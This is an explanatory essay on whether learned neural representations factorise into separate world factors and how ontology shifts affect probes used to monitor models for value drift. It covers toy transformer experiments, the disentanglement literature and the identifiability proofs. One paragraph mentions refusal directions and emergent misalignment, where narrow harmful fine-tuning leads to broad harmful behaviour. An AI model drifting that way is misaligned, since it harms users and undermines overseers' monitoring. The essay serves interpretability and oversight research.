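# Do learned world representations factorise, and do ontology shifts respect the factors?

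## What factors and ontology shifts are

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into long lists of numbers that carry information about what the input describes. This information is the network's representation of the world. A *factor* is a part of the world that can vary while the others stay fixed, such as an object's shape or colour. The representation may keep factors in separate places or mix them together. Further training sometimes changes the terms in which a network represents the world, which is called an *ontology shift*. How far such a shift spreads matters to anyone who monitors a model for value drift (a change over time in what it favours, refuses or pursues), because many monitoring tools take readings from fixed places inside the model.

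The definitions use a toy world that contains one object at a time. Each object has one of five shapes, one of four colours and one of three sizes, so there are sixty kinds of object. A network receives a stream of clues about the current object and learns to predict the next clue.

### Activations, subspaces and probes

The numbers that a network computes for a given input are its *activations*. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads a running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any layer as the sum of the encoded input and everything that the layers so far have added.

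If the stream has 120 entries, each of its states is a point in 120-dimensional space. If replacing a small object with a large one always shifts this point by roughly the same vector, that vector is a size direction. Four colours with no natural order need up to three directions, which together span a colour *subspace*. One way to find this subspace is the "vary-one" procedure from *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), which varies colour while holding the other factors fixed and takes the few directions along which the activations change most.

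A *linear probe* is a simpler tool that predicts a property such as "red" by computing a weighted sum of the activations and adding a constant. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but a flexible enough probe can learn arbitrary labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy. The network may also never use the information the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers can delete the part of the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes, though an unchanged output proves little if the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

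*Fine-tuning* means training a network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as one containing only clues about fruit. It changes the network's weights, so the same input produces different activations. A probe trained before fine-tuning keeps its old weights.

### Counting dimensions

A network that has seen only a few clues must work with probabilities. There are sixty probabilities for sixty kinds of object, and 59 of them are free because they sum to one. A *joint representation* tracks all 59. A *factored representation* tracks shape, colour and size separately, which takes 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 dimensions. For factors with d₁, d₂, … dimensions of hidden state, Shai and colleagues give the joint count as (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 and the factored count as (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. Their test world has five factors of three dimensions each, so the joint count is 242 and the factored count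 is 10.

Despite this saving, a factored representation can lose the link between factors. Suppose the clues have narrowed the object down to a red ball or a blue cube, with equal odds. Tracked separately, colour is equally likely to be red or blue, and shape is equally likely to be ball or cube. Multiplying these probabilities gives each of the four combinations a quarter, so half the probability now sits on red cubes and blue balls, which the clues have ruled out. Shai and colleagues show that nothing is lost when the factors start out unlinked and are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the current clue is known, each factor's hidden state evolves separately from the others.

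### Independence, orthogonality and modularity

Discussions of factored representations use three terms that are easy to confuse. *Independence* is a statistical property of the data. An object's colour and size are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. *Orthogonality* is a property of directions in the representation. If the colour and size subspaces are at right angles, moving within one doesn't change the position in the other. *Modularity* is a property of single units, and is the one of the three that would let a researcher understand a network one neuron at a time. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call a code modular when each of its dimensions carries information about at most one factor.

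Orthogonality does not imply modularity. For example, if size moves the activity of two neurons along (1, 1) and lightness moves it along (1, −1), the directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both factors. In *The geometry of cognition*, a review of recordings from neural populations in the brain, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) stress that signals for sensation, memory and decision can occupy nearly orthogonal dimensions while individual neurons respond to mixtures of them.

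Within one layer, strict modularity guarantees orthogonality, because two factors that share no neuron have directions with no nonzero entries in common. This guarantee doesn't extend to the residual stream, which those neurons write to. A neuron that encodes only "red" and another that encodes only "large" satisfy the definition even if they write along directions 60 degrees apart.

Independence in the data settles neither question, since a network can store two independent factors along slanted directions and two correlated ones at right angles. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examines what does produce modular neurons, at least in one family of models. In these models, activity cannot fall below zero, and all activity uses energy. Suppose lightness and size each run from −1 to 1 and are uncorrelated.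 A neuron that responds to their sum needs a constant added to keep its activity non-negative. If small dark objects exist, the sum reaches −2, so the constant must be 2, and it uses 4 units of energy (the constant squared). Two separate neurons with constants of 1 use only 2 units in total. If small dark objects are removed so that the sum never drops below −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1 and uses 1 unit, less than the separate neurons. Modularity therefore depends on whether extreme values occur together. Correlations reduce it much less when all combinations of extreme values still occur. In the paper's image task, even independent factors did not produce modular neurons without the constraints on activity and energy.

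Correlations between factors also complicate measurement. The modularity score in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) compares how much information each dimension of a code carries about its best-matched factor and about its second-best. If most large objects are red, a dimension that encodes only size also carries information about colour, and the score drops. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, warns about this problem. Dorrell and colleagues avoid it by measuring how much information a neuron carries about one factor when all the others are known.

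*Disentanglement*, the aim of giving each factor its own separate part of the representation, has many definitions. One of the clearest is in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which also uses size, shape and colour. In a generator that draws objects from a few numerical dials, the first dial disentangles size if size never changes while that dial is fixed (*consistency*) and nothing but size changes when only that dial moves (*restrictiveness*). A dial that sets size and colour together can be consistent but not restrictive. If a dial changes only size but a second dial changes size too, the first is restrictive but not consistent, because size can change while it is fixed. Neither condition requires the factors to be statistically independent. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) also allows each factor a subspace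 of several dimensions instead of a single dial, as the four colours require.

### Five kinds of change

An *ontology* is the set of entities, properties and relations that an agent or model uses to describe the world. An ontology shift changes that set. When the toy network revises "probably red" to "probably green", it changes a belief but keeps the same ontology. At least five different kinds of event can look like an ontology shift from the outside, and they differ greatly in how disruptive they are.

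An ontology shift can add **a new value to an existing factor**. If purple objects appear for the first time, colour gains a value but remains the same factor. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) works through a case of this kind, in which an agent whose model of a corridor has four locations learns that there are five.

Sometimes a model has to relearn the rule for one factor but can keep the terms it already uses. For example, objects that used to keep their colour might now fade from red to blue.

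**A rotation of the whole space** turns every direction in the residual stream together, and the weights that write to the stream and read from it turn to match. Distances, angles and outputs all stay the same. This is possible because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation on the stream singles out particular axes. A rotation is not an ontology shift, but it can look like one. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) examines a vision network before and after fine-tuning to recognise individual animals. Probe directions for an animal's sex had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of about 0.95 between the two versions in the first layer, falling to 0.25 in the last. The paper cautions that such a fall need not mean the concept has changed, since the space around it may have moved. After applying each version's probes directly to the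 other, the researchers concluded that the concept's geometry had largely survived through most of the network, with real reshaping near the output.

An ontology shift can add a new factor or split an existing one. For example, objects might gain a texture, rough or smooth, which adds a factor. Colour might split if the four colours are dark red, pale red, dark blue and pale blue. The network may then come to track hue and lightness separately, using one dimension for each instead of three for colour as a whole.

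**A redrawing of all the factors.** The objects turn out to be passing patterns on a grid of tiles, and the network now tracks tiles. Each old factor depends on many new ones. In de Blanc's classic example, an agent has a goal about temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's goal is no longer defined.

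The dimension counts show how a factored representation can limit the damage from an ontology shift. The table is based on the assumption that the network makes the smallest adjustment it can and changes nothing else.

| Change | Factored dimensions | Joint dimensions | A colour probe trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 59 | works |
| Purple appears | 10 | 74 | works for the four old colours |
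| Colours begin to fade | 9 | 59 | works |
| The whole space rotates | 9 | 59 | fails |
| Texture appears | 10 | 119 | works |
| Tiles replace objects | depends on the tiles | depends on the tiles | has no colour subspace to read |

A new two-valued factor adds one dimension to the factored representation and sixty to the joint representation. The harmless rotation stops the probe from working, but the new fading rule does not.

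### Local inside, global in behaviour

A change is *local in representation* if it moves a few factors and leaves most alone. Judging whether a factor has moved requires comparing it with others. Suppose that after fine-tuning on fruit, the colour directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with their original versions. If shape, size and twenty unrelated control directions all have a similarity of 0.95, the change is local. If everything is near 0.4, either the whole space has rotated or much has changed at once. To tell these apart, one can fit a single rotation to the control directions, undo it, and check whether colour still differs more than the rest. Tools that compare two models by their learned dictionaries of features do not yet solve this problem. According to Barez and colleagues, they cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it only rotated.

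The comparison also needs a noise floor. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which studies how concept directions turn from layer to layer, splits the examples for each concept in half, estimates the direction from each half, and checks how well the two estimates agree. The same check works for comparisons across training. If two estimates from the same model agree only to 0.7, a fall to 0.7 after fine-tuning is little evidence that the direction has changed.

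Random directions are weak controls because they account for so little of the variation in a model's activations. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), they averaged at most 0.26%, while a learned direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82%. A learned direction for an unrelated concept is a fairer control. Without controls, even a strong result can mislead. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that shifts in the directions for several alignment concepts track changes in a model's behaviour, with all seven correlations statistically significant. But the same correlations could appear if every direction in the model shifted together.

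A change can be local in representation but global in behaviour. Suppose the toy network answers ten questions about each object, such as whether it is ripe, whether it is safe and what it costs, and eight of the answers depend on colour. Swapping red and green inside the colour subspace leaves six of the nine dimensions untouched, but it may change up to eight of the ten answers for red and green objects. A rotation does the opposite, moving every direction without changing any answers.

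Something close to the colour swap occurs in real language models. To get a "refusal" direction, researchers subtract the average activations on requests the model accepts from the average on requests it refuses. Adding this vector to the residual stream, or removing it, can strongly change how often the model refuses. Barez and colleagues note that such an intervention may affect several features at once, so it does not prove that refusal is a single factor. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broad harmful behaviour, is also a behavioural finding and does not by itself show how much the model's internal representations have changed.

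### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether trained networks factor the world. The factored world hypothesis of Shai and colleagues is that transformers are biased towards factored representations, even where a joint one would predict better. A more sceptical position is that data alone cannot determine the factors, because a model can match the data exactly while its internal variables still mix the true ones, as Shu and colleagues point out. The most pessimistic position is that ordinary training leaves networks fractured and entangled, with single concepts split into disconnected pieces and separate concepts tied together.

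They also disagree about whether a change of concepts respects whatever factors exist. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system whose modules match the causal mechanisms of the world may need to adapt only a few of them when its environment changes. The opposing view is that concepts depend on one another so heavily that a narrow change spreads through many of them. De Blanc's quantum example suggests that after a deep enough change, the old factors may have no counterparts in the new ontology.

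## The view that prediction leads networks to factor the world

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. To predict well, a network must track the hidden conditions that shape the text, and a factored representation is the most compact way to track many of them. Shai and colleagues derived precise predictions from this idea and tested them on small transformers trained on data from processes with known factors. Their work builds on an earlier experiment with a single hidden process.

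### Belief states in the residual stream

In that experiment, from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A predictor never observes the state, so the best it can do is assign each state a probability and update all three after every token. These probabilities are its *belief state*. Since they sum to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points reached by Mess3 sequences form a fractal.

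The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 residual-stream activations to the correct belief state, and the mapped points formed the fractal. A flexible enough map might produce any shape from any data, so they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs and refitted the map. All the points then fell in the middle of the triangle.

On another process, the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. The process has 36 belief states, many of which agree about the next token but disagree about later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The belief-state geometry appeared only when the researchers read all the layers together.

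Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether the trained Mess3 network uses the belief states that a linear map recovers. When they moved the network's activations along the directions found by ordinary least-squares regression, the output barely changed. Ordinary regression can put a huge weight on a direction along which the activations hardly vary, as long as that direction correlates slightly with the target. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reconstructed the belief states about forty times less accurately, but moving the activations along its directions changed the predictions mostly as the theory requires. So the network uses a plane that encodes beliefs, but the triangle of belief states is more distorted in that plane than the near-perfect fractal suggested.

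### Why separate beliefs can stay separate

The factoring paper replaces the belief state with a more general object, the *predictive vector* η, which contains everything that past tokens reveal about future ones. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾. In a hidden Markov model, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After token x, the new predictive vector is

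η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. Two contexts with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions about everything that follows.

Suppose the process has two factors with separate vectors η₁ and η₂. Their tensor product, η₁ ⊗ η₂, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a probability for each combination of states. A predictive vector of this form is a *product state*. The process is conditionally independent if every token's matrix splits in the same way, into T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾. The rules of the tensor product then give

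(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾) = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ η₂T₂⁽ˣ⁾

The right-hand side is again a product, and so is its normalising constant. A product state therefore stays a product state after every token, and a network can update each factor's vector without using the others. The same holds for any number of factors.

Ten numbers, two for each of five three-state factors, are enough to specify any product state, but the product states form a curved surface that spans all 242 dimensions of the joint space. A network that stored the joint probabilities directly would therefore spread its activations over many more than ten dimensions, even if its beliefs never left that surface. This difference makes factored and joint representations distinguishable in practice.

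### Two switches and a noisy channel

The smallest useful case has two binary factors, which can be treated as hidden switches. Shai and colleagues work through it in symbols; here each of their probabilities is set to one half. A switch that is off always emits a 1, and half the time it turns on. A switch that is on is equally likely to emit a 1 and stay on or to emit a 0 and turn off, so a switch that has just emitted a 0 is always off. The network receives one letter for each pair of outputs: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11.

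At the start, each switch is equally likely to be on or off. If the first letter is D, both switches emitted a 1, and each is now on with probability 2/3. The probability that both are on is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Two numbers, one probability for each switch, describe the situation completely, whereas the joint representation uses three. The saving grows quickly with the number of switches. Twenty would need 20 dimensions in factored form and 1,048,575 in joint form.

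The switches may even influence each other. Suppose the left switch's output determines how readily the right one turns on. Their histories are then linked, but each letter shows what the left switch emitted, and therefore which rule applies to the right switch. A predictor that starts from a product state can therefore still update its beliefs about the two switches separately.

Noise breaks this arrangement. Suppose the letters pass through a channel that replaces one letter in four with one of the other three, chosen at random, and the first letter to arrive is A. A genuine A would mean that both switches are off, but genuine A's are rare, so the probability that this one is genuine is only 3/8. Combining the case where the A is genuine with the case where it is a replacement gives the beliefs in the first row of the table. The second row shows the beliefs the network would recover if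 it stored only the probability that each switch is off, which is 2/3 for both, and multiplied the switches' probabilities together.

| | Both off | Only left on | Only right on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Product of separate beliefs | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

The switches never interact, but the beliefs about them are now correlated. If the right switch turns out to be off, the A was more likely to be genuine, so the probability that the left switch is off rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The factored form loses this correlation, which makes its predictions slightly less accurate. It gives a 10.2% probability that the next letter to arrive is another A, while the correct probability is 11.1%.

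### Five hidden factors

The factored world hypothesis predicts how many dimensions a network's activations occupy. It also predicts that the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, and that networks factor even when they have room for the joint form or when factoring makes them less accurate.

To test it, Shai and colleagues ran five processes side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, with three possible outputs each. The other two, called Bloch Walks, had four possible outputs each and a memory that behaves like a single quantum bit, which takes three numbers to describe. Each combination of the five outputs became one token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. A four-layer transformer received only these arbitrary token numbers, so nothing in its input indicated that each token combined five separate outputs.

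The researchers then counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to cover 95% of the variation in the activations. The count fell from about 100 before training to 11 after it, close to the factored prediction of 10. The joint representation would need about 135 directions at the same threshold, which is a fairer comparison than its full 242. The network's residual stream has only 120 dimensions, too few for even those 135, so the main run could not show a preference for factoring over the joint form. However, a network with 480 dimensions, enough to hold the full joint form, also factored.

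The vary-one procedure, which changes one factor's outputs while holding the others fixed, gave similar results. The five factors' subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. The Bloch Walk factors needed about four dimensions each, instead of the two that the theory predicts.

Matching dimension counts are weaker evidence of orthogonality than Shai and colleagues suggest. Two lines 60 degrees apart span a two-dimensional plane, just as perpendicular lines do, so the counts match in both cases. The paper also measures overlap more directly, using the angles between subspaces. This overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of factors, though only in the two strongest directions of each factor. The main structure is therefore close to orthogonal, with some overlap in the weaker directions.

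Factoring begins in the network's embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector before the first layer. After training, the embedding used only about 12 dimensions, the number needed to record the five outputs separately (two for each three-way output and three for each four-way output). Different directions in the embedding sorted the tokens by different hidden outputs.

In a further run, the factors formed a chain in which each factor's rules depended on the outputs of the factors before it. Because the token reveals every factor's output, the theory still predicts ten dimensions, and the trained network used ten.

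The least-squares problem that Emneby and colleagues identified affects part of this evidence. Shai and colleagues also used regression to recover the five belief geometries, and good recovery alone would not show that the network uses them. The vary-one subspaces are stronger evidence because they consist of the directions along which activations vary most, and the geometries also appear there. But the paper reports no interventions. A direct test would move the activations within one factor's subspace and check whether only the predictions about that factor change.

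*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) found less clear evidence of factoring in a nearly identical toy model, which combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks with different settings. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Groups of these features recovered all five factors, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89. However, the planes that best displayed one factor also separated the outputs of others, which Levinson calls cross-component entanglement. This may still be consistent with the original result, because the planes came from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance and can mix orthogonal factors that vary by similar amounts. Levinson did not repeat the vary-one test, which would have shown whether the two results conflict. The study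 is also not fully independent, since Simplex, the organisation where most of the factoring paper's researchers work, provided funding and computing resources.

### Training when factoring loses information

The noisy channel tests whether networks tend to factor even when factoring reduces accuracy. Shai and colleagues corrupted between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens and trained a new network at each level. Every network's representation collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% corruption, it stayed close to the factored form. At 10% and above, it later spread into more dimensions, spreading further at higher noise levels, and the network recovered some of the lost accuracy. Even at 50%, the final pattern resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

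Shai and colleagues describe the factored form as an attractor that networks find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure. A simpler explanation is that training tends to pick up first whatever improves predictions most, and separate beliefs may provide most of the improvement. In the switch example, the noisy A carries about 0.21 bits of information about the two switches. About 0.16 of those bits concern the switches individually, and only 0.04 concern the link between them. A network with no built-in bias toward factoring could still learn the larger part first. Telling these explanations apart would require a process in which most of the information lies in the combination of factors. If networks trained on it still factored first, the case for a built-in bias would be much stronger.

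The result held in part for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a running state. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, about ten dimensions covered 95% of the variation, but a network with 64 dimensions needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, were already less compact at 32 dimensions. All of these networks contained linear maps to the five factors, and even a recurrent network with room for the joint form stayed closer to the factored form. Some tendency to factor therefore extends beyond transformers, though its strength depends on architecture and width.

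### From toy networks to language models

Shai and colleagues argue that the pressure to factor should be extreme in the largest models, because the joint form would be impossibly large. Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, but a joint representation of thirteen two-valued factors would need 8,191. Any model that tracks more than a handful of factors must therefore compress the joint representation.

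However, compression need not produce orthogonal factors. A model could track a few closely linked conditions jointly and the rest separately. It could ignore correlations that rarely matter, or store many conditions along directions that are not quite orthogonal and so interfere slightly. The dimension-saving argument rules out the full joint representation, but not these alternatives or the fractured representations that some researchers expect from ordinary training.

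The toy data also makes factoring unusually easy. Each token reveals all five outputs exactly. A word in ordinary text is more like a token from the noisy channel, because it gives partial and ambiguous evidence about many things. Each factor's belief state also corresponds exactly to its next-output probabilities, so the experiments can't show whether the network factors its beliefs about the hidden states or only its predictions of the next token. For independent factors, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum with one term per factor. A network's output layer computes sums, so factored predictions would be convenient even if the network didn't factor its beliefs.

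Sequence length raises a further doubt. Most of the experiments used eight tokens, and checks at 33 and 101 gave similar dimension counts. Over eight tokens, a network that updates a belief at every step is hard to tell from one that combines the last few tokens by a fixed formula. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model used such a formula. The transformer's output map nearly matched the best linear formula for the last eight tokens.

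Dai and colleagues also gave pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models as prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B, they could read the correct belief state from the activations, including a noisy version of the fractal, and changing it steered the predictions. But among the practical algorithms they compared, statistics over a short window of tokens had the strongest effect on the output. In OLMo-2-1B, they could read the belief state, but replacing the entire activation vector at that point did not steer the prediction. They conclude that language models make approximate predictions from recent tokens instead of updating optimally, even where longer memory would predict better. This weakens the claim that networks carry the full predictive vector. Networks could still factor the world, because they can also store window statistics for independent factors separately.

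Two other studies from 2026 move closer to natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while a program pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction every twenty tokens or so. A network of 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, partly tracked which direction was active. A linear map recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control network, whose training text jumped between directions at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the signal came from recognising the current direction rather than from having learned the ring. Because the text has only one planted variable, the experiment tests belief tracking but not factoring.

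*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) reports the most direct test of factoring in pretrained models. The test documents switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. A model that follows the pattern needs two timers, which count the sentences since the last change of language and the last change of topic. In ten open models, Zhang and Marin-Llobet located a plane for each timer, removed it from the activations and trained a new decoder on what remained. Removing the language plane cut accuracy on the language timer from 90% to 43%, where guessing gives 33%. Removing the topic plane instead left it at 89%. The topic timer showed the same pattern more weakly, because the decoders could barely read it even before a plane was removed (49% accuracy).

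The timers were therefore separable but not orthogonal. Their planes were about 54 degrees apart on average, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes, and each contained some information about the other timer. The timers' effects on the activations were mostly additive, with interactions accounting for about 10% of the variation between averages, compared with 5% in simulated data with exactly additive effects. Moving the activations from one timer value to another changed what a decoder read in 94% of cases. However, the researchers checked only one such shift against the models' output, and it had no consistent effect on which language came next. The factors are therefore easier to read than to control at this site, though the models may use the timers at other layers or positions.

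Curved representations also make control harder. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a language model represents the mean and spread of a distribution it infers from a prompt. The beliefs lie on curved surfaces, and pushing the activations in a straight line to change one quantity can also change the other. Interventions that follow the curve avoid this side effect. Two quantities can therefore be distinct factors in the world without each having the fixed straight direction that the simplest factored picture assumes.

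In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the factors and then looked for them. Levinson instead searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, for any groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a hidden state would. In five of the thirteen candidates found, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and none of three random control groups passed this test. For one of the five, possibly concerned with grammatical person, steering also moved the text in the expected direction, but only slightly more reliably than for the best control group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The search also treats each group on its own, so it does not show whether different groups occupy separate subspaces.

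## The view that data alone cannot fix the factors

For ordinary images or text, nobody has a list of factors to look for. Disentanglement researchers tried to train networks to find the factors themselves from unlabelled data. Their methods worked on some simple images, but a later proof showed that no method is guaranteed to find the factors from the data alone.

### The β-VAE

Researchers at DeepMind introduced the best-known method, the β-VAE, in 2017. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called *latents*, and then rebuilds the image from them. For each latent, the encoder outputs a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training maximises

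E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the image, z the latents, q(z|x) the encoder's bell curves, and p(z) a fixed *prior* in which the latents are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image after receiving the noisy latents. The second term penalises the information that the latents carry about the image. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far the curves for this image depart from the prior. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image carries no information and incurs no penalty. If a latent's values follow the prior across the whole dataset, its average KL divergence is −ln σ, so halving σ adds 0.69 nats, or one bit. β sets the weight of the penalty. At β = 1 the objective is the same as for an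 ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE). Higher values make the network transmit less information, which usually makes reconstruction less accurate.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE (β = 150) on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, while the β-VAE used two. They also gave a simplified model the true factors of some slightly richer images and gradually increased the amount of information it could encode. The model encoded position first, then size, then shape and finally rotation.

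This ordering is the basis of their explanation for why a factor might get its own latent. Some factors need more precision than others, and the encoder can set precision only for individual latents. Suppose position needs σ = 0.1 but size only σ = 0.5. Encoding them in separate latents takes ln 10 + ln 2, or about 3.0 nats. If the latents instead carried the scaled sum and difference of position and size, both would need σ = 0.1 to keep position accurate, which would take 2 ln 10, or about 4.6 nats. If both factors needed the same precision, the two codes would take the same number of nats.

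### One set of images, two sets of factors

The underlying difficulty is easiest to see with two factors. Let lightness z₁ and size z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder can rotate them back to z₁ and z₂ and then apply the original decoder, so it produces the same images with the same frequencies. Yet raising u₁ makes an object both lighter and larger. Images alone, however many there are, therefore cannot determine whether the true factors are z₁ and z₂ or u₁ and u₂.

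*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this rotation to show that such models are not *identifiable*. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. In practice, researchers accept harmless differences, such as listing the factors in another order or rescaling one of them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond the normal distribution, which looks the same from every angle, to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible transformations leave the factors' distribution unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old factor. The proof converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles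 to standard normal values, rotates these, and reverses the conversions. For example, an object at the 84th percentile for lightness and the 50th for size has normal values of 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, or the 76th and 24th percentiles. Darkening the object to the 50th percentile for lightness moves both new latents to the 50th, although its size has not changed.

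A method that receives only images can't distinguish between the two descriptions, so any representation it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of them. In 1999, researchers reached a similar conclusion about *independent component analysis* (ICA), which recovers independent signals from mixtures, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. ICA can recover the sources from a linear mixture as long as at most one source is Gaussian (normally distributed), but it can't if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

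### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real images might still have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the VAE on seven sets of simple images, with six regularisation strengths (weights on the added penalty) and 50 random seeds for each setting. One variant, FactorVAE, directly penalises statistical dependence between latents. More recently, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines the β-VAE and FactorVAE penalties into one.

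On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. In many cases, the seed made a run with a bad setting score higher than a run with a good one.

Without labels, researchers could not reliably recognise a good run from reconstruction error, KL divergence or similar quantities. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another in only 59.3% of trials, compared with about half by chance. Disentanglement scores also require labels, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, reports that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

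Stronger penalties generally made the random draws of the latents less correlated, as intended, but usually made their means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. All six methods were VAEs with the same architecture, so the study does not show how differently built networks would behave.

### What extra assumptions can recover

To restore identifiability, researchers need an assumption that the true factors satisfy and the rotated ones violate.

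**Labels or time.** Suppose each image is labelled day or night. Lightness and size both have variance 1 by day, but the variance of lightness rises to 4 at night. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ at night is then ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so requiring independence under each label can rule them out. If only the average lightness changed, the covariance would stay at zero and this requirement would not reveal the rotation.

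Khemakhem and colleagues generalise this argument. They assume that the factors are independent once the label is known, that the label changes their distributions in enough different ways, and that no two settings of the factors produce the same noise-free image. The data then determine the factors up to a rescaling of each and a linear mixing. If the label changes more than just the factors' averages, the mixing usually reduces to a reordering. A time index can serve as the label. The method in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each moment came from. These methods can require many segments or labels. Wu (2026) points out in *Beyond ICA* that they need more than 2d for d Gaussian factors.

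**Paired views.** If two images show objects of the same size but different lightness, one true latent stays fixed while both rotated latents change. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved that such pairs are enough to recover every factor, up to order and rescaling. Their proof assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible process that generates the images. The learner must know how many factors change between the two images, but not which ones, and the set of shared factors must vary enough from pair to pair to isolate each factor.

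In practice, the algorithm from Locatello and colleagues even estimates how many factors changed. It compares the encoder's distributions for the two images and averages the latents that differ least. Across more than 15,000 models and five datasets, including one of robot arm photographs, they reliably learned disentangled representations without using labels to pick the best models. Pairs can also be easier to collect than labels. Shu and colleagues give the example of photographing different people in the same glasses instead of defining labels for styles of glasses.

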